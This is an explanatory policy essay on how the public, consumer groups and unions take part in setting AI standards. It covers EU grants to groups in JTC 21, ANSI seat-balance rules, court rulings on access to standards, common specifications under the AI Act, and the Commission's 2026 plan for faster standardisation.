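Public pressure on AI companies is probably strongest where children are involved. In 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59% of 1,022 voters opposed the ban. Support for keeping state laws rose to 70% when the question mentioned that a ban could roll back protections for children online. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety, and its second question included a reason to agree, but politicians can use the same argument.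 The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Many state governments had also objected to losing their powers, so children's safety wasn't the only reason.

Politicians clearly think the subject wins votes. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI during his 2026 campaign, according to Hashim and colleagues. In late 2025, Common Sense Media was promoting a California ballot measure on AI and children (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*). A lawsuit can reveal more detail than a ballot measure, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal tests.

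California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, shows that this pressure can shape the details of a law. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The legislature wrote this number, which any parent can understand, into the statute itself. It didn't set a number for any test of dangerous capabilities in SB 53.

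The same law lets companies decide how to make the harder measurements. They must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts among users. The law doesn't name a method or say how many test conversations a company should run, so a company could run too few to notice a rare but dangerous failure.

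## Ways to give the public a place in standard-setting, and how they have worked

Voters may push legislators to act on children's safety, but very few will read a draft standard. Consumer groups and unions can read drafts on their behalf if somebody pays. Governments and standards bodies have tried paying for this work. They have also limited the seats any one interest can hold, published more documents, and had officials write or check technical texts themselves.

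### Paying for public-interest experts

Regulation 1025/2012, the law that governs European standardisation, lets the EU fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission reported the average yearly grants and described what each organisation does in JTC 21.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
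|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions much |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and is active in several working groups |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the group on risk and quality management |

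The grants cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to AI. They total about €4.2 million a year, slightly less than one cent per EU resident. A tax can collect a cent from each of 450 million people, but a consumer group could not, for the reasons Olson gave. The largest grant goes to small firms, which have a commercial reason to take part anyway.

If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ANEC's grant would pay for at most 13, with nothing left for an office. Those experts would have to cover everything consumers buy. One of Gornet's interviewees spent 300 hours a year on a single JTC 21 working group. At that rate, following all five working groups would take 1,500 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job.

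None of these organisations can vote on a draft, so they have to make their case before the vote. The Commission consults them before it sends a standardisation request, and their experts can propose wording in the working groups. Few members of JTC 21 write anything, so an expert who brings a well-drafted paragraph has a fair chance of getting it into the text. But if the company experts object, the organisation has to persuade the national standards bodies one by one, and industry often holds half the seats on the national committees that instruct those bodies.

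In its 2025 evaluation of the regulation, the Commission found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' participation costs, and that both the funding and their technical work had grown. The organisations still had trouble contributing to international standards, and they thought patchy participation at national level reduced their influence in Europe. The main obstacles were the length and cost of the process, the governance of standards bodies, and a shortage of people who know how standards work. The difficulty of contributing to international standards is especially serious for AI because JTC 21 takes so many of its texts from ISO and IEC.

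All this measures money and activity. Finding out whether the grants have made any standard stricter would require a list of the changes that ANEC or the ETUC asked for and the ones they got. The Commission could make such a list a condition of funding. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy doesn't seem to prevent this, since it lets contributors keep using their own contributions as long as doing so doesn't harm the common work.

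### Limits on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and sets rules for their committees in its *Essential Requirements*. Under its usual test of balance, no category of interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on a committee that writes other standards. If a committee is out of balance, the organisation has to look for more members from the missing groups, but ANSI's rules don't provide money to pay those members.

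A 24-member committee on AI testing could give eight seats to AI developers, eight to companies that build products on the developers' models, as users, and eight to consultants, testing laboratories and professors, as general interest. The committee would then count as balanced without including any consumers. Limiting developers to eight seats could still help consumers, because the companies that buy AI models may want the developers to test more. If a draft needs two-thirds of the votes, the eight developers can't block it alone.

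A company can also get around a limit on committee seats by recruiting people to vote for its side. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, considered allowing plastic pipes for wiring in buildings. One of its expert panels approved the proposal. Makers of steel pipe then recruited 230 people to join the association, including one company's sales director's wife, paid more than $100,000 for them to attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's directors let the result stand because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. The plastic pipe maker sued under antitrust law and won, and the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

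An earlier case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), involved only two members of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. The vice-chairman was a manager at the leading maker of a safety device for boilers. He helped write a letter asking the society about a rival's design, and the chairman sent back an answer that the manager's company used to tell customers the rival's device was unsafe. A better mix of members might not have prevented this, because most of the subcommittee never saw the letter.

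Both cases reached the courts because a rival company had lost money and could afford to sue. Consumers who got a slightly weaker standard would rarely find out, and none would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. The cases show how balance can fail, but they can't tell us how often it does. To measure the effect of a limit on seats, a researcher would have to compare similar committees with and without a limit, and allow for the likelihood that committees that adopt one already care more about fairness.

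European law sets no such limit. Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012 requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate the participation of all relevant groups, and CEN reports every year on how it does so. Much of the report's information comes from a survey of CEN's own members, the national standards bodies.

The Commission objected that conflict-of-interest rules would shut out every AI provider. That objection doesn't apply to a cap on seats, which would still leave developers a third of the committee. The Commission also argued that private standards bodies decide their own structure. About fifteen people do most of JTC 21's work, and one company can speak through several national delegations, so limiting hours and repeated representation is probably more important than limiting seats.

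### Opening the documents

Nobody can enforce a limit on a company's committee seats without knowing which experts the company employs. So far, the public has gained access to finished standards but not to the documents that would show who wrote them.

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org in the United States and Right to Know in Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, whose members sell these texts. The EU's Court of Justice overruled the Commission in March 2024, reasoning that people must be able to read the law, which includes harmonised standards.

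The ruling became relevant to AI in October 2026, when the Official Journal cited EN 18286. A small developer can now get a copy for free, and a consumer group can check which decisions the standard leaves to companies, though the group will have to wait for a revision to get anything changed.

Kroet reported lawyers' warnings that free access to standards would also cost national standards bodies substantial sales. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, asked whether the Commission would start paying for standards to be written, buy licences or publish them itself. If no public money replaces the lost sales, standards bodies may depend more on membership fees, which large companies can pay most easily. Veale also objected that the ruling left drafting "behind closed doors".

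The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that data protection and copyright kept it from sharing JTC 21's minutes and member lists with the public. Anyone who wanted to read them could ask to join the committee through a national standards body, but that is hardly a realistic way for a journalist or a voter to find out who attended a meeting.

Corporate Europe Observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission answered that the court's ruling doesn't cover drafts and minutes, and that it has to refuse access because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that it didn't hold the documents, and EU rules on access apply only to documents that an institution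 holds. However, several Commission officials have a login to the platform where JTC 21 keeps the documents. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked the Commission to review its refusal but didn't.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

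In her decision of 25 November, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to involve civil society more. She also called for more openness and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to ignore.

The Commission can put some pressure on the standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC must send it any draft it asks for, and its standardisation request for AI obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and other groups. In its next request, the Commission might be able to require them to publish a list of the employers represented on each working group and the number of people from each. This would reveal no personal data or copyrighted text. Publishing the committee's replies to comments from the public enquiry would be even more useful, because outsiders could see which requests the committee accepted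 and why.

Some secrecy is useful because experts may find it harder to drop their employer's position if the employer can read everything they say, and because a half-finished draft can mislead companies that start designing products around it. These reasons justify closing meetings better than they justify hiding who attended. The EU code of practice shows that work can continue when drafts are public. Rights groups could see that discrimination had been dropped from the compulsory list, and they got it partly restored. If JTC 21 removed a similar duty between two working drafts, only its members and the participating bodies would know.

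### Officials as authors or reviewers

The EU could also take some of the drafting away from the standards bodies. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission may write common specifications if the standards bodies reject its request, miss their deadline or deliver a text that doesn't match the request, or if the relevant standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It must consult an advisory forum in which the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members. A company that doesn't follow the common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

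Yeung and Shaw argue for using common specifications where a standard is politically contested. Discrimination in hiring is one example. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, engineers can calculate that the rate for women is 70% of the rate for men, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether that is acceptable. In 1978 four American government agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a ratio below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination. Statisticians have criticised the rule because small employers can fall below 80% by chance. Still, people could find out which agencies had chosen the number and complain to them.

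The Commission's medical rules already contain the kind of detail that AI laws leave out, which weakens the objection that officials know too little about AI to write such detail themselves. Its common specifications for high-risk blood tests, *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107*, require the maker of a first-line HIV test to try it on at least 400 samples that are positive for HIV-1, the main type of the virus, and on samples from at least 5,000 blood donors. If the test detects the virus in all 400, its true failure rate is unlikely to be above 0.75%. An AI rule could set a minimum number of attempts in the same way.

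HIV tests are easier to specify than AI safety tests, though, because laboratories know which samples contain the virus, while nobody has a list of all the dangerous things a new AI model can do. Expertise in blood testing is also spread across public hospitals and laboratories. Much of the expertise on the most capable AI models is inside the companies. Government evaluators have some, but they still rely on developers for access.

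Speed is a harder problem, because the Commission has to draft common specifications, consult the forum and put them to a committee of the member states before it can adopt them. In February 2026 it said that any substitute for JTC 21's late standards would have to be ready when the duties began to apply. It was considering issuing guidance instead, which would be faster but wouldn't bring a presumption of conformity. Now that the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties, lack of time is a weaker reason for not adopting common specifications.

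Like companies, KAN, a German body in which employers, unions and the state work together on safety at work, has doubts about common specifications. It published a critical assessment of them in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. A union that has spent years earning a place on a technical committee could lose it if officials take over the drafting. The Commission is also exposed to pressure that a technical committee can more easily ignore, such as a call from a head of government. Having a public body write the tests makes it clearer whom to blame if they are weak, but doesn't guarantee that they will be any good.

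The Commission can instead leave the drafting to the committee and review the result. Its refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 forced JTC 21 to write a different standard, which shows that this can work. The ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission would now also check each AI standard it had requested before that standard went to public enquiry. Mistakes are easier to correct at that stage, and consumer groups won't waste their comments on clauses the Commission would reject anyway.

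But a review can miss a weak test. A hacking test with only ten attempts could satisfy the Commission's criteria on clear wording and repeatable tests. Officials would have to argue that ten attempts don't give the level of protection the law requires. They have the authority to do so, but the standards body can reply that the number of attempts is technical content, which the Commission may not interfere with. The Act doesn't say how many attempts are enough. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, calls for stronger independent oversight, with more public participation, of both the standards and the checks on whether products meet them.

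### The Commission's plan for faster standards

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one from 2012. It expects the changes to cut the average time needed to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would

- set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests;
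- define common specifications as a "targeted fallback";
- let companies use some interim documents to show that they comply while the full standard is unfinished;
- let other standards organisations contribute when the work is urgent or highly specialised;
- strengthen the duty to ensure that small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively; and
- create free online collections of standards written under EU law, as the 2024 judgment implies.

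None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree. Yeung and Shaw also want more than a fallback. A fallback helps when a standard is late or poor, but a politically contested standard may be finished on time and satisfy every expert on the committee.

The first reactions came largely from groups with a professional interest in standards. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, Adach (2026) welcomed the plan in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and expected open-source communities to benefit significantly. SMEunited, an association of small firms, warned that the plan could reduce the role of standards to supporting EU legislation, although firms also use them to compete, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). In December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards (SBS) and the builders'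 federation EBC published their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which supports the plan's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. These groups have permanent staff and can publish a joint position within two months, which is some evidence for Olson's argument.

The plan could help or hurt consumer groups, environmental groups and unions. The duty to make participation effective could help them, depending on who decides what counts as effective. Letting in other standards organisations could make their work harder, because they would have more meetings to follow and no automatic place in them. Large AI companies already take part in many industry consortia. But some of the other standards organisations are much more open than CEN. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules,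 lets anyone join its mailing lists for free and publishes its drafts and minutes. A consumer expert might find it easier to work there than in JTC 21.

Interim documents carry a clearer risk. If companies can rely on an early text to show that they comply, they will build their procedures around it, and later changes will cost them money. Public-interest groups would then have to get their changes accepted before the interim text appears, perhaps before the public enquiry.

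Faster drafting may favour companies with permanent staff, depending on how the standards bodies save the two years. Suppose a standard takes an expert 300 hours a year for six years, or 1,800 hours in all. If the bodies cut two years of waiting and unnecessary meetings, the total falls to 1,200 hours, and a consumer group with one part-time expert gains as much as anyone. The 2025 evaluation listed long procedures among the main obstacles for such groups, so this would be an improvement. But if the bodies fit the same 1,800 hours into four years, the expert needs 450 hours a year. A large company can assign a second engineer, but a consumer group whose expert has only 300 hours a year will miss a third of the work.

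JTC 21 has already tried to speed up, mostly by fitting the same work into less time. CEN and CENELEC asked it to use small drafting groups, and its newer calendar sets strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the ETUC. If a group has 72 hours of meetings to answer 600 comments, each comment gets about seven minutes. In that time, a participant could correct a definition but could hardly explain to sceptical engineers why a test needs a hundred attempts.

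More funding could make up for much of this disadvantage. If the pace rises by half, the four publicly funded organisations would need about half as much again to keep up, or €2.1 million a year, which is less than half a cent per EU resident.
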